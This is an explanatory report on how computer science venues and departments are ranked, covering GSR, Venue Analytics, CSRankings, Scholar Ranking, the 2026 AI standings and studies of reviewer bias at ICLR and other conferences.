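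Yu tested one of these choices by varying the 75% between 50% and 100%, and reports that at most 12 computer science venues changed tier. All 12 were conferences, though, so more than one in ten conferences changed tier. Universities shouldn't use GSR's conference scores until someone corrects these errors, which others can do because its code and data are public.

### Citations to preprints

Databases give different citation counts for the same conference partly because AI researchers often cite a paper's preprint instead of its conference version. A database that links the two versions can credit the conference with all the citations, including those made before it accepted the paper. If the database doesn't link them, the conference's count omits many of these citations.

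This may help explain why Yu, who used OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, found an h5-index of 173 for ICLR, compared with Google's 362 for the same years. A ranking that depends on one database may therefore reflect how well that database matches preprints to conferences.

Google Scholar's *2016 Scholar Metrics Released* (2016) included preprints from arXiv and an economics archive among the publications it ranked, but its *2021 Scholar Metrics Released* (2021) mentions only journals and selected conferences. Google still counts citations from articles outside the venues it ranks, so a preprint that cites a conference's papers can raise that conference's h5-index.

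### Gaming

Researchers can inflate citation counts by citing themselves, trading citations with colleagues, or asking authors whose papers they review to cite them. This is one reason CSRankings doesn't use citations to rank departments. The h5-index is hard to manipulate at a very large conference. NeurIPS would need 381 papers with at least 381 citations each to raise its index by ten points, which is more than a small group could arrange. At a small conference, a few extra citations to papers just below the threshold can raise the index noticeably.

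Organisers can also raise a score without misconduct. They can raise the h5-index by accepting more papers, or average citations per paper by rejecting good papers on rarely cited subjects. GSR's penalty for self-citation discourages the crudest manipulation, but it doesn't apply to a venue just below the 30% limit, and it doesn't catch two venues whose authors agree to cite each other.

### A ranking without citations

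*Venue Analytics* (Keselman, 2019) ranks venues by the careers of the people who publish there. The method assumes that a paper at a good venue brings its author closer to a professorship, a grant or a high salary, and estimates each venue's value from those rewards.

The data come from DBLP and cover almost 3 million papers by 1.8 million authors at 11,255 conferences and journals from 1970 to 2019. Keselman built a table, *A*, with a row for each author and a column for each venue. Each cell contains the number of papers the author published at that venue. A list, *b*, contains the reward each author received. The venue scores, *x*, are the coefficients of a linear regression, chosen to make *Ax* as close as possible to *b*.

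Suppose one researcher has two papers at venue P, one at venue Q and $400,000 in grants. Another has one paper at P, three at Q and $450,000. The only values that fit both are $150,000 for a paper at P and $100,000 for a paper at Q. With many thousands of researchers, no set of scores fits everyone, so the model minimises the total error. It also penalises large scores, so a venue gets a large score only when the evidence for it is strong.

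Keselman ran the regression separately for three rewards, then averaged the results. The table shows how well each version matched the h-indices of computer science professors at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Reward | Data | Correlation with professors' h-indices | Bias that Keselman notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty status | Whether an author is a professor at one of 40 leading universities | 0.68 | Favours theoretical computer science |
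| Grants | 407,012 awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 1970–2018 | 0.66 | Favours robotics |
| Salary | 2,436 professors at the University of California, 2015–2017 | 0.36 | Senior professors earn more |
| All three combined | | 0.77 | |

Despite these biases, the three versions rank venues similarly, with correlations of 0.91 between faculty status and grants, 0.86 between grants and salary, and 0.84 between faculty status and salary. The salary data are the weakest. They come from one university system and include some people who probably aren't computer scientists, because Keselman matched names automatically and DBLP also lists some chemistry, biology and economics venues.

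The model spreads the value of each paper over about ten years and estimates a separate score for each year, so it can follow a venue's rise or decline. The penalty for large scores pushed down small, selective venues, so Keselman adjusted for size by giving each paper less credit if its venue published many papers that year. The strength of this adjustment is arbitrary, and the order of venues changes with such settings, so there is no single official ranking. In one comparison of about 1,000 venues, the scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the venues' h-indices. Their correlation with the number of papers was 0.25, compared with 0.41 for the h-index, so Keselman's scores depend less on size.

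The scores are less useful for judging people. Keselman rates a researcher by adding up the venue scores of their papers. Among 148 professors, these totals had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of papers each had written. The totals predicted citations as well as paper counts did, with a correlation of 0.66 for both, and predicted h-indices slightly worse than paper counts did.

A deeper problem is that the method is circular, because it measures what institutions already reward. If hiring committees prefer people with NeurIPS papers, more of those people become professors and NeurIPS's score rises, whether or not its papers are better. A university that used the scores to hire would reinforce that preference. Keselman acknowledges that the scores carry over any bias in hiring, pay and funding. For example, they may undervalue areas whose researchers tend to leave for industry or that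 need little grant money.

Agreement with other rankings can't prove that the scores are right. Keselman used the scores to rank universities, and the result matched the 2018 *US News* ranking better than any of the other recent rankings tested. But *US News* surveys academics about departments' reputations, and academics also decide whom to hire and fund, so the comparison is partly circular. The faculty version is circular in another way, because Keselman took the 40 leading universities from CSRankings, which gave the venues that CSRankings counts an advantage from the start.

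## How CSRankings turns conference papers into a ranking of departments

CSRankings, the website Keselman used for the list of 40 leading universities, ranks computer science departments by the papers their professors publish at about 60 selected conferences. Emery Berger of the University of Massachusetts Amherst built it as an alternative to a reputation survey by the magazine *US News*. The site publishes its code and data, so anyone can check how it ranked a department. The ranking depends heavily on which conferences, areas and years it counts. Chinese universities hold most of the top places in AI in the early 2026 standings, while American universities lead the overall ranking when the count goes back to 1970.

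### The survey that Berger wanted to replace

*US News* ranks American doctoral programs in computer science by surveying academics. According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, the survey goes to department heads and directors of graduate studies. They rate each program from 1 (marginal) to 5 (outstanding) and can skip any they don't know, as Shi, Chanda and colleagues explain in *Scholar Ranking 2023* (2023). A program's score is its average rating, provided at least ten people rated it. The magazine doesn't release the individual responses.

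Berger, Blackburn and colleagues (2018), in *GOTO Rankings Considered Helpful*, objected that nobody knows enough about every department and every area of computer science to make even an informed guess. Middling departments are the hardest to rate because they may be strong in some areas and weak in others, so the rating depends on the respondent's own specialty. Reputation also lags, so a department that improves may wait years for people to notice. The magazine's staff didn't seem to understand the field either. Their page on programming languages described the area as training in several languages, when it is research on how to design languages and reason about programs.

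*US News* also ranks universities worldwide, but that ranking counted journal articles and ignored conference papers. The CRA asked the magazine to withdraw the ranking, and the magazine declined. Berger and colleagues pointed out that one edition put King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia 13th in the world for computer science, which they thought nobody familiar with the field would believe.

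The CRA then adopted four criteria for rankings, which Berger and colleagues shortened to "GOTO":

- Good data: someone has cleaned and curated the data.
- Open: others can get the data, at least to verify the results.
- Transparent: the whole method is public.
- Objective: the ranking uses attributes that people can measure.

The name is a joke about a famous 1968 letter by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, which argued against the "go to" instruction in programming. Berger and colleagues knew of two rankings that met the criteria, CSRankings and CSmetrics. CSmetrics ranks whole institutions, includes company laboratories and takes account of citations. Berger and colleagues asked departments to boycott *US News* by neither filling in its surveys nor publicising its results.

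*The Real Problem with the US News Rankings* argues that even a corrected survey would produce only an opaque list, whereas a reader of CSRankings can go from a department to its professors and their papers. This is useful to someone choosing a doctoral adviser. *To PhD applicants* (2017) recommends CSRankings to anyone who needs a ranking and tells applicants not even to click on the *US News* one, because the visit earns the magazine advertising money.

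Despite this hostility, the two rankings largely agree. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the 2022 *US News* scores and CSRankings' scores (on a logarithmic scale), so the survey can't be as baseless as its critics suggest. But the comparison covers departments with anywhere from 3 to 170 professors, and any sensible measure would separate the strongest of these from the weakest, so the correlation is little evidence that the rankings agree on the order of the top 20.

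Shi and colleagues also found some support for the complaint about uninformed respondents. They built their own ranking from professors' citations, and its correlation with the *US News* survey was 0.91 among the 73 programs that the survey scored at 2.8 or higher, but 0.67 among the other 112. Perhaps respondents don't know those 112 departments well, though the narrower range of scores would also lower the correlation. Northeastern University, which seems to have hired many professors, fits the complaint about lag. Its *US News* score rose from 2.7 to 3.6 between two surveys, while the citation model predicted 3.2 and 4.0.

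### From a paper to credit

CSRankings starts with a list of all full-time, tenure-track professors who can supervise a doctoral student in computer science without a co-supervisor. "Full-time" means an appointment of at least 75% for the whole academic year. Professors in any department, such as electrical engineering or biology, can count because the site is mainly for people looking for a doctoral program. In March 2025 the list had 30,402 professors at 646 universities, according to Luo.

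The site looks up each professor in DBLP and keeps papers of at least six pages from its selected conferences, which excludes abstracts and most short papers. It treats the remaining papers alike, so a NeurIPS poster counts as much as a best paper award winner.

Volunteers update the list by submitting changes through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can correct a mistake, but professors count only if someone has added them. In the site's early years, some researchers dismissed it because colleagues were missing (in one laboratory, almost half of them). Supporters answered that the critics should add the names themselves. That is a fair answer from a volunteer project, but relying on volunteers makes the data most complete for departments that care about their rank. A department can also lose credit if a professor's name on the list doesn't match the name in DBLP.

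Each author of a paper with *N* authors gets 1/*N* of a credit, but only the credit of professors on the list counts toward their department. Suppose a paper has five authors: two professors from one department, a professor from another, and two students. The first department gets 0.4 and the second 0.2. The students' 0.4 doesn't count toward any department unless they later become professors and join the list.

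Berger considered dividing the credit only among the listed professors but rejected the idea because their shares would change whenever a co-author joined or left the list. A professor would gain if a junior collaborator failed to get tenure, or if a former student never became a professor. Working with a company would also earn a professor more credit than working with another university, because company researchers aren't on the list.

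A department can improve its rank by adding more of its own professors to a paper, although CSRankings says that splitting credit makes it impossible to gain just by adding authors. A paper by one professor and three students earns the department 0.25, and adding a second professor from the department raises this to 0.4. Adding students or outsiders does reduce the department's share. Splitting credit also favours subjects with small teams. In computer security, for example, theoretical papers tend to have fewer authors than papers about building systems, so each brings in more credit per author.

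### Why breadth raises the score

The credit a department earns in one area is its adjusted count, *c*. CSRankings combines the areas with a geometric mean, after adding 1 to each count:

score = ((*c*₁ + 1) × (*c*₂ + 1) × … × (*c*ₙ + 1))^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of areas

A department with counts of 15, 8, 3 and 0 in four areas scores 4.90, the fourth root of 16 × 9 × 4 × 1 = 576. The formula adds 1 to each count because a single empty area would otherwise reduce the product to zero. If one credit moves from the first area to the empty one, the counts become 14, 8, 3 and 1, and the product becomes 15 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 1,080. The score rises 17% to 5.73, although the department still has 26 credits.

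The formula multiplies the counts because areas differ so much in size. From 2019 to 2023, the three machine learning conferences published 22,851 papers, while the three main algorithms conferences published 2,121. Machine learning would dominate algorithms if the counts were added, but when they are multiplied, only proportional changes matter. A group that goes from 3 credits to 7 in algorithms doubles its factor from 4 to 8, which helps the department as much as going from 63 to 127 in machine learning.

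The formula's drawback is that it strongly favors breadth. In Luo's example, where each paper counts as one credit, a university with 10 papers in each of two areas scores 11, while one with 50 papers in one area and none in the other scores only 7.1. The second university would need 120 papers in that area to match the first. Small departments can't easily cover all 27 areas, so the formula also affects how much size matters in the ranking.

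A department can also fake breadth fairly easily, because CSRankings assigns each paper to an area based on its conference. A department with many NeurIPS papers and none in information retrieval, the study of search, can gain by sending its next paper about search to SIGIR, the main retrieval conference, without changing its research. Berger describes the ranking as hard to game because getting into these conferences is hard, but that difficulty limits how many papers a department can publish more than how it spreads them across areas.

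### Which areas and conferences count

Most of the areas follow the ACM's special interest groups. An area qualifies only if its leading conferences have published papers from at least 50 R1 universities (those in the top US research category) over the past ten years. Berger requires this because he thinks a ranking means little in an area where few departments are active.

Within an area, the site counts only a few conferences, which must be roughly equal in submissions, selectivity and impact. Otherwise professors could earn the same credit by choosing the easiest one. Berger consulted professors at a range of institutions and, in some disputed cases, the site surveyed recent program committees of the area's undisputed top conferences. The AI conferences that Luo found on the list in March 2025 were:

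| Area | Conferences | Papers, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | AAAI, IJCAI | 11,662 |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 16,751 |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 22,851 |
| Natural language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 9,420 |
| The web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 2,854 |

In July 2026 Berger's site, *CSRankings*, still divided AI into these five areas. Each has equal weight when a user ranks departments for AI alone, although machine learning has eight times as many papers as the web and retrieval. Suppose a department has 40 credits in machine learning and 5 in retrieval. One more credit in machine learning raises its AI score by 0.5%, while one more in retrieval raises it by 3.1%. The general area, which includes IJCAI and AAAI but not NeurIPS, has a similar advantage. For many departments, a paper at IJCAI therefore adds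 more to the score than one at NeurIPS, even though CCF has moved IJCAI down to class B. The rule about equivalent conferences doesn't prevent this, because it applies only within an area.

CSRankings leaves out many respected conferences, including AISTATS and the machine learning theory conference COLT. It lists others but counts them only if the user switches them on. The best-known dispute is about one of these, KDD, a leading conference on data mining (finding patterns in large collections of data).

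Fournier-Viger's *Some shortcomings of CSRankings* compares KDD with the two large robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS. KDD accepts 10–20% of submissions but isn't counted by default, while ICRA and IROS accept 43% and 49% and are. ICDE, a conference on databases and data mining that accepts about 19%, isn't counted by default either. Fournier-Viger's later post, *CSRankings*, adds that several people had complained on GitHub and that someone who runs the site had announced a possible change, but nothing had changed more than a year later.

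The comparison of acceptance rates is the weaker part of this argument, because acceptance rates are unreliable and the geometric mean keeps robotics papers from competing directly with data mining papers. The omission matters more, since a professor who publishes mainly at KDD adds almost nothing to a department's default score, although the work may be excellent. CSRankings' general explanation is that it leaves out conferences that aren't roughly equivalent to the others in their area, but data mining doesn't have an area of its own.

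The effect of adding KDD to CSRankings would depend largely on whether it joined the machine learning area or a new one. Suppose two departments have identical counts, including 30 credits in machine learning, except that one also has 10 credits from KDD. If KDD joined the machine learning area, that department would score 6% higher than the other in the AI ranking. Fournier-Viger would prefer a separate area for data mining, with KDD and at least one other conference. If that became a sixth AI area, the same department would score 49% higher.

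### What the count leaves out

In *Why I Don't Recommend CSRankings.org*, Guzdial argues that the ranking is objective only in the sense that a computer can calculate it. Someone had to decide what to count, and Guzdial disagrees with the values behind those decisions. The ranking is centred on America, favours established conferences over new ones, and gives no credit to computer scientists who publish with collaborators in other fields. Guzdial studies computing education and publishes in venues for educational psychology and history teaching, which CSRankings doesn't count.

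Part of this is out of date or overstated. By March 2025 the site had an area for computer science education, although its only conference was SIGCSE and the more specialised ICER was still missing. Guzdial also writes that new areas have to wait ten years, but the rule requires 50 universities to publish within a ten-year period, so a subject that grows as fast as deep learning did could qualify much sooner. A small subject may never qualify, however good it is. Fournier-Viger's example is intelligent tutoring systems, programs that teach students individually, whose two main conferences are both too small for the list.

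The objection about other disciplines is harder to answer. CSRankings doesn't count papers in *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS* because DBLP doesn't index those journals, but this means a computer scientist who publishes a major discovery in *Nature* gets less credit than one who publishes a routine conference paper. Luo notes that researchers in bioinformatics and education publish more in journals than at conferences, so the count may misjudge whole areas. Fournier-Viger adds that several countries value journals more highly than conferences.

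Berger and colleagues accept that people may disagree about venues and weights, but argue that everyone can see the choices, whereas a survey doesn't show why a respondent gave a department 3 out of 5. Berger admits that the site is counting beans, and says the aim is to "count the right beans". Disclosure makes a bad choice easier to criticise, but Guzdial's point still holds, because publishing a rule doesn't make it neutral.

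Fournier-Viger suggests copying the code and data to start a fairer ranking, but the site's licence forbids distributing anything built from them. A rival would have to start again from DBLP and compile its own list of professors. CSRankings still meets the GOTO criteria, which require only that others can verify the data.

### How much work is a paper?

CSRankings treats all areas equally, regardless of how hard it is to publish in each. Luo estimated this difficulty for 2019 to 2023 by dividing the number of CSRankings-listed professors active in each area by the number of papers at its conferences. Professors who published in several areas were split equally among them. Machine learning had about 1,717 professors for 22,851 papers, or 0.075 per paper, and algorithms had 483 for 2,121, or 0.228. An algorithms paper therefore takes about three times as much of a professor's effort, which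 Luo writes as 3.03 "ICLR points".

Papers on programming languages scored 5.03 points and papers on operating systems 4.31. Language processing (1.08), robotics (0.86) and computer vision (0.83) were close to machine learning. The robotics score suggests that the field's conferences aren't unusually easy to get into by the standards of AI, despite their high acceptance rates.

Some of the estimates are hard to believe. A paper at AAAI or IJCAI gets 1.89 points, as if it took nearly twice as much work as one at NeurIPS. The equal split probably causes much of this. A professor with twenty papers at NeurIPS and one at AAAI counts as half a person in each area, as if the AAAI paper took as much work as the other twenty combined. The method also counts every paper at a conference but only the professors on CSRankings' list, so the many machine learning papers from companies make professors in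 that area look more productive than they are. The gap between machine learning and theory is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Luo then ranked universities by total points, still dividing each paper among its authors, and compared the result with CSRankings. For 1970–2024, the two lists have the same top ten. Lower down, specialised universities rank higher on Luo's list. Princeton rises from 29th to 17th because it has over four times as many points in algorithms as in its next best area. For 2019–2023, Zhejiang University rises from 17th to 9th and KAIST, in South Korea, from 18th to 13th, both because of their work in AI. Northeastern, whose papers are spread evenly across areas, falls from 19th to 25th. The geometric mean therefore has little effect on which universities reach the top over the long period, but it can move a specialised university by ten places.

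Luo warns that the points measure average effort, not a subject's difficulty or merit. If universities rewarded professors for points, professors might move to areas where each paper earns more points.

### The standings in 2026

The years selected matter at least as much as the formula. These are positions in CSRankings across all areas, as Luo recorded them in March 2025:

| University | 1970–2024 | 2019–2023 |
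|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | 1 |
| Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | 2 | 2 |
| MIT | 3 | 8 |
| California, Berkeley | 4 | 14 |
| Stanford | 6 | 15 |
| Tsinghua | 13 | 3 |
| Peking | 20 | 6 |

CSRankings credits papers to the professors on its current list, including papers they wrote while working elsewhere. A count that starts in 1970 therefore mostly measures the careers of a department's current professors rather than the department's history. A long period favours departments with many senior professors, while a short one favours those that have recently hired or expanded.

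By early 2026 the Chinese universities had moved further ahead. Writing for Peking University, Wu (2026) reports in *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings* that the university came first in AI. Chinese universities held the top eight places and 13 of the top 20 in AI, and seven of the top ten in computer science as a whole. Peking's count included 165 machine learning papers, and 13 of its professors had each published more than ten papers at leading conferences.

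Eight days later, Ngo (2026), in *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI*, gave a different order. Tsinghua was first, Peking second and Carnegie Mellon third, with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore eighth and KAIST tenth. The other five universities in the top ten were Chinese. Wu and Ngo both call their list the 2026 ranking, but neither gives the years selected. CSRankings has no fixed annual edition because users choose the years and areas themselves, so the two orders probably come from different settings. Peking's most prolific professor had 19 papers, which suggests that its figures cover a short period. In both versions, at least seven of the top ten universities for AI are Chinese.

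Other universities do state their settings. Technion's *At the Forefront of AI* reports that the Israeli university ranked 21st in AI and tenth in machine learning for 2005–2025. The University of Macau reports that it ranked 18th in computer systems and seventh in high-performance computing for 2023–2025. These claims are easy to check. But with 27 areas and decades of data, a university can try many combinations and advertise the best one, so a position means very little without its years and areas.

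China's lead in AI is in the number of papers that leading conferences accept. Those papers passed the same review as everyone else's, but counting them doesn't measure their influence. IREG Observatory's *Constructing computer science rankings with AI* describes how students at the University of Oregon and the University of California, Santa Cruz tried to measure influence. They had a language model read papers from AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identify the earlier studies that had influenced each one. Carnegie Mellon came first, followed by Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua. The project is at an early stage, and critics have warned about duplicate data and influences that the model may have made up. Influence also takes years to build, so even if the model made no mistakes, a ranking like this would be slow to reflect a recent rise in Chinese research.

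## How far rankings favour large and wealthy institutions

Critics who say that department rankings favour large and wealthy universities may mean that the formula rewards size, that the choice of venues favours some countries and fields, or that rich institutions find it easier to publish at the venues that count. Each is true of CSRankings to some degree. Size matters most. A department that loses half its faculty can score a third less, even if everyone who remains publishes as much as before. Favouritism by reviewers and area chairs probably changes the number of papers a department publishes at ICLR by only a few per cent, although it gets more attention than size.

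### How much size matters

CSRankings' *Frequently asked questions* says the geometric mean corrects for differences in size between research areas. The score still depends on the size of the department. For example, a department with adjusted counts of 15, 8, 3 and 0 scores 4.90. If it split into two equal halves, each would have counts of 7.5, 4, 1.5 and 0 and would score 3.21 (the fourth root of 8.5 × 5 × 2.5 × 1 = 106.25). That is 34% lower, although output per person is unchanged.

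Large departments can also cover many research areas more easily. A department of nine professors who each earn 3 credits in a different one of the site's 27 areas scores 1.59. Hiring 18 more professors with the same output raises the score to 4 if each works in a new area, but only to 2.15 if they are spread evenly across the existing nine. A department of nine can't cover all 27 areas unless its professors each publish in several.

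There is a reasonable case for CSRankings favouring large departments, because size matters to its main readers, who are choosing a doctoral programme. In a department with ten strong machine learning professors, a student can find another adviser if the first one leaves or turns out to be a bad match. Students who haven't settled on a subject also benefit from a department's breadth.

But a doctoral student usually works with only one or two advisers, and a department's total doesn't show how good the typical adviser is. A university that wants to know how well its department uses its money also needs output per person. In the example of the nine professors, the department has 3 credits per professor both before and after the hiring.

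Per-person figures would create problems of their own. Departments now have a reason to list all their professors on CSRankings, but if the site ranked averages, they would have a reason to leave off those who publish little. Hiring young professors could lower the average for a few years, and in a small department one very productive person could change it a lot.

Some evidence suggests that leading departments publish more mainly because they have more people. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) covers papers from ACM's conferences and workshops between 1990 and 2012. Authors at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford published about as many papers each as authors elsewhere. Among researchers whose publications spanned at least five years, those at the four universities published slightly more. But the data include students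 and workshop papers, and leave out NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, which ACM doesn't sponsor. The four departments may have a bigger advantage per person at the selective conferences that CSRankings counts.

### Scholar Ranking

Scholar Ranking, developed by researchers at Temple University, depends less on size because it combines averages with totals. In *Peer Assessment of CS Doctoral Programs Shows Strong Correlation with Faculty Citations*, Vucetic, Chanda and colleagues (2018) looked up *t10*, the number of citations to a professor's tenth most cited paper, for 4,728 professors at 173 American departments. Among associate and full professors, the median was 89, and the top tenth had at least 370.

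The formula is:

score = 1 + 0.058√*m* + 0.059√*g* + 0.121√*c*₄₀ + 0.127√*c*₆₀

Here *m* is the median t10 of a department's associate and full professors, and *g* is the geometric mean. The number of professors doesn't affect these two averages, but it does affect *c*₄₀ and *c*₆₀, which count the professors whose t10 is higher than that of 40% and 60% of senior professors nationally. Vucetic and colleagues left assistant professors out of the averages so that departments wouldn't lose points for hiring young people.

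Halving a department's faculty lowers its score much less here than in CSRankings. Princeton scored 4.6 in the 2023 edition, and would score 4.2 with half as many professors and the same mix of citations. The lowest possible score is 1 in both systems, so Princeton would lose 12% of its points above the minimum, compared with 43% for the department in the CSRankings example.

The 2023 data, from Shi and colleagues, show how different the totals and averages can be:

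| Department | Professors | Median t10 | Professors above the 60% mark | Share of professors | *US News* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 170 | 280 | 84 | 49% | 4.9 |
| Stanford | 64 | 707 | 53 | 83% | 4.9 |
| Princeton | 48 | 360 | 30 | 63% | 4.5 |
| Caltech | 21 | 240 | 12 | 57% | 4.3 |
| Purdue | 72 | 137 | 17 | 24% | 4.0 |
| City University of New York (Graduate Center) | 99 | 37 | 13 | 13% | 2.1 |

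Carnegie Mellon has the largest number of highly cited professors, but a Stanford professor is much more likely to be highly cited. Both departments received the maximum published score of 5, but without that cap the formula would give Stanford 5.97 and Carnegie Mellon 5.42. Size alone isn't enough for a high position, as New York's Graduate Center shows.

Vucetic and colleagues chose the weights to match the *US News* reputation survey as closely as possible, with a correlation of 0.935 across 119 departments. Shi and colleagues applied the same formula to new citations and a new survey and got 0.939, so it wasn't just fitted to the quirks of one survey. But this agreement doesn't show that the ranking is fair to small departments. If the academics who answer the survey overrate large departments because they know more people there, a formula fitted to their answers will overrate those departments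 too.

Rankings may well favour large and wealthy institutions. Survey scores correlated with department size at 0.676 in the first study and 0.755 in the second, although the second also included the weakest departments, which tends to raise a correlation. Several departments with fewer than 25 professors, such as Lehigh's, scored at least 0.6 points lower in the survey than their citations predicted. Vucetic and colleagues suspect that many respondents didn't know anyone at these departments.

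The survey also seems to rate computer science departments higher for belonging to a famous university. Vucetic and colleagues added *US News*'s general score for each university to the model and found that two departments with identical citations could differ by up to 0.49 points on the five-point scale. CSRankings avoids this particular bias because it gives a paper the same credit wherever its authors work.

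### Countries and fields

CSRankings' threshold of 50 R1 universities doesn't count research done outside the United States. A subject that 45 R1 universities work on wouldn't qualify, even if 100 universities in Europe and Asia also worked on it. Guzdial, who publishes at international meetings on computing education, including Koli Calling and WiPSCE, notes that some of them might have fewer than 50 Americans attending.

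This rule affects which subjects count, but a foreign university gets full credit for papers in those subjects. The rule harms a foreign university only if it is strong in a subject that few American universities study. It hasn't held back Chinese universities in AI, where they hold most of the top places, because American universities work on AI too. CSRankings could remove most of this bias by counting research universities anywhere in the world towards the threshold.

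The division into areas probably matters more for universities that specialise in AI. The copy of the list that Chen, Duan and colleagues reproduce has five AI areas and twelve computer systems areas, including databases, networks and operating systems. If a department doubles its factor (its count plus one) in all five AI areas, its overall score rises by 14%, compared with 36% if it does so in all twelve systems areas. This helps explain why Zhejiang University and KAIST, which are strong in AI, ranked higher on Luo's list than on CSRankings.

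Fournier-Viger points out that some countries value journals above conferences, so leaving out journals also puts universities in those countries at a disadvantage. A professor there may build a successful career by publishing in journals but add nothing to the department's ranking. DBLP lacks the general science journals, but it indexes many computer science journals, and the site could count articles from these. It would then have to decide which journals are equivalent to NeurIPS or ICML, and some papers would count twice because they are published in both conference and journal versions.

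The site doesn't rank companies or include their employees, partly because companies don't usually publish staff directories. Someone using it to find out where leading AI research happens therefore won't see Google or Microsoft. Universities also get less credit for papers they write with companies. A department gets 0.5 for a paper by a professor and a student, but only 0.25 if two company researchers join them. Leading universities write the most papers with companies, so this rule slightly reduces their advantage, though the partnerships may also let them publish papers they couldn't have written alone.

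### Do reviewers favour well-known institutions?

Reviewers seem to favour famous institutions when they can see who wrote a paper. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who couldn't. The researchers estimated how much a famous name helped, using the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality.

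The odds of a positive review were 1.58 times as high for papers from the top 50 universities, 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, and 2.10 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. In the model, a paper of average quality with none of these advantages had about a 14% chance of a positive review from a reviewer who knew who the authors were. The chance was 20% for a similar paper from a top university and 25% for one from a top company.

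These estimates may be too high. The correlation between the two blinded reviewers' scores was only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality. If papers from top universities really are better, the model will attribute some of that difference to the university's name. The reviewers who saw names were also more likely to bid for papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups of reviewers may have differed in expertise or interest. Tomkins and colleagues ended the experiment before the final decisions, so it doesn't show how many more papers from the favoured institutions the conference would have accepted.

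Studies in other fields show a similar pattern, but less consistently. *The present and future of peer review* cites a study of medical conference abstracts in which reviewers who knew who the authors were favoured prestigious American institutions and English-speaking countries. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, where hiding names lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. But in Tomkins and colleagues' account of what appears to be the same trial, hiding names didn't significantly affect authors at the very top institutions, while those at middle-ranking institutions did worse.

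The main machine learning conferences now hide authors' names from reviewers, which should remove much of this bias. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 5,027 ICLR papers, which found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the conference made the change. But when the scores don't settle a decision, an area chair decides, and may have seen the paper on arXiv with its authors' names.

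*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found no meaningful relation between a university's rank and the scores reviewers gave its papers at ICLR from 2017 to 2020. At equal scores, however, area chairs were more likely to accept papers from the top ten universities, as if their average score had been 0.15 points higher. This is fairly weak evidence of bias, although the paper calls it strong. Three universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell) accounted for most of the effect. Google's papers got no advantage, and Microsoft's did worse than their scores predicted. When the analysis also controlled for the last author's citation record, the university effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.072).

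Chen, Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result. Among 5,313 borderline ICLR papers from 2017 to 2022, they matched those from high-ranking institutions with similar papers from elsewhere. The odds of acceptance were 17–18% lower for the high-ranking institutions, although both estimates are compatible with no difference. They ranked institutions by their accepted ICLR papers, including those from the same year. This should make high-ranking institutions look more successful, so it probably doesn't explain their lower odds.

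The largest and newest study, *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), examined 10,416 borderline ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025. The researchers split the data into two parts and compared papers with the same scores. Chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 percentage points less often in one part and 1.6 points less often in the other. A stricter test, which shuffled the institutions' labels at random, couldn't distinguish either gap from chance. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026, collected after they had registered their plan. The gap in those papers was 2.8 points and was statistically significant on the stricter test (*p* = 0.033).

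In the 2019–2025 data, the gap was 3.4 points among papers posted on arXiv before the decision and 0.2 among the rest. Tran and colleagues also found that posting early clearly helped Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell in 2020, but not other universities. This suggests that chairs recognise some papers and are influenced by the names on them. But authors who post early may differ in other ways, and nobody knows which preprints the chairs had seen.

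If chairs held papers from less famous institutions to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should be better than average. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this. Accepted papers from institutions outside the top 25 later received fewer citations than papers with the same scores from top institutions. But an institution's fame can attract citations regardless of a paper's quality, so the comparison doesn't rule out a higher standard. Chairs may also be using an institution's name as a clue to quality, which double-blind review is supposed to prevent even when the clue is accurate.

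The same study found no consistent bias against countries outside the rich, democratic West. From 2019 to 2025, the acceptance rate for borderline papers from those countries was about 0.4 percentage points higher than for other papers with equal scores. In 2026 it was 1.5 points lower, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

Even if the whole 2.8-point gap in 2026 came from bias, it would have little effect on a ranking. Borderline papers were about 40% of those that ICLR 2026 accepted or rejected after review, so the gap lowers the overall acceptance rate by about 1.1 points, which at a rate of 39% means about 3% fewer accepted papers. The disadvantage could grow over time, since a rejection can make it harder to get the next grant or job. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that rejected papers from less famous institutions ended up at lower-ranked venues than the extent of their revisions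 would predict, and CSRankings does not count papers at most of those venues.

### Computing power and company partners

Wealth probably matters more before a paper reaches the reviewers, because many AI experiments need expensive computers. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites an estimate that DeepMind spent $35 million training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab, the largest in the world, was $90 million. Companies can also offer higher salaries, and large ones hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

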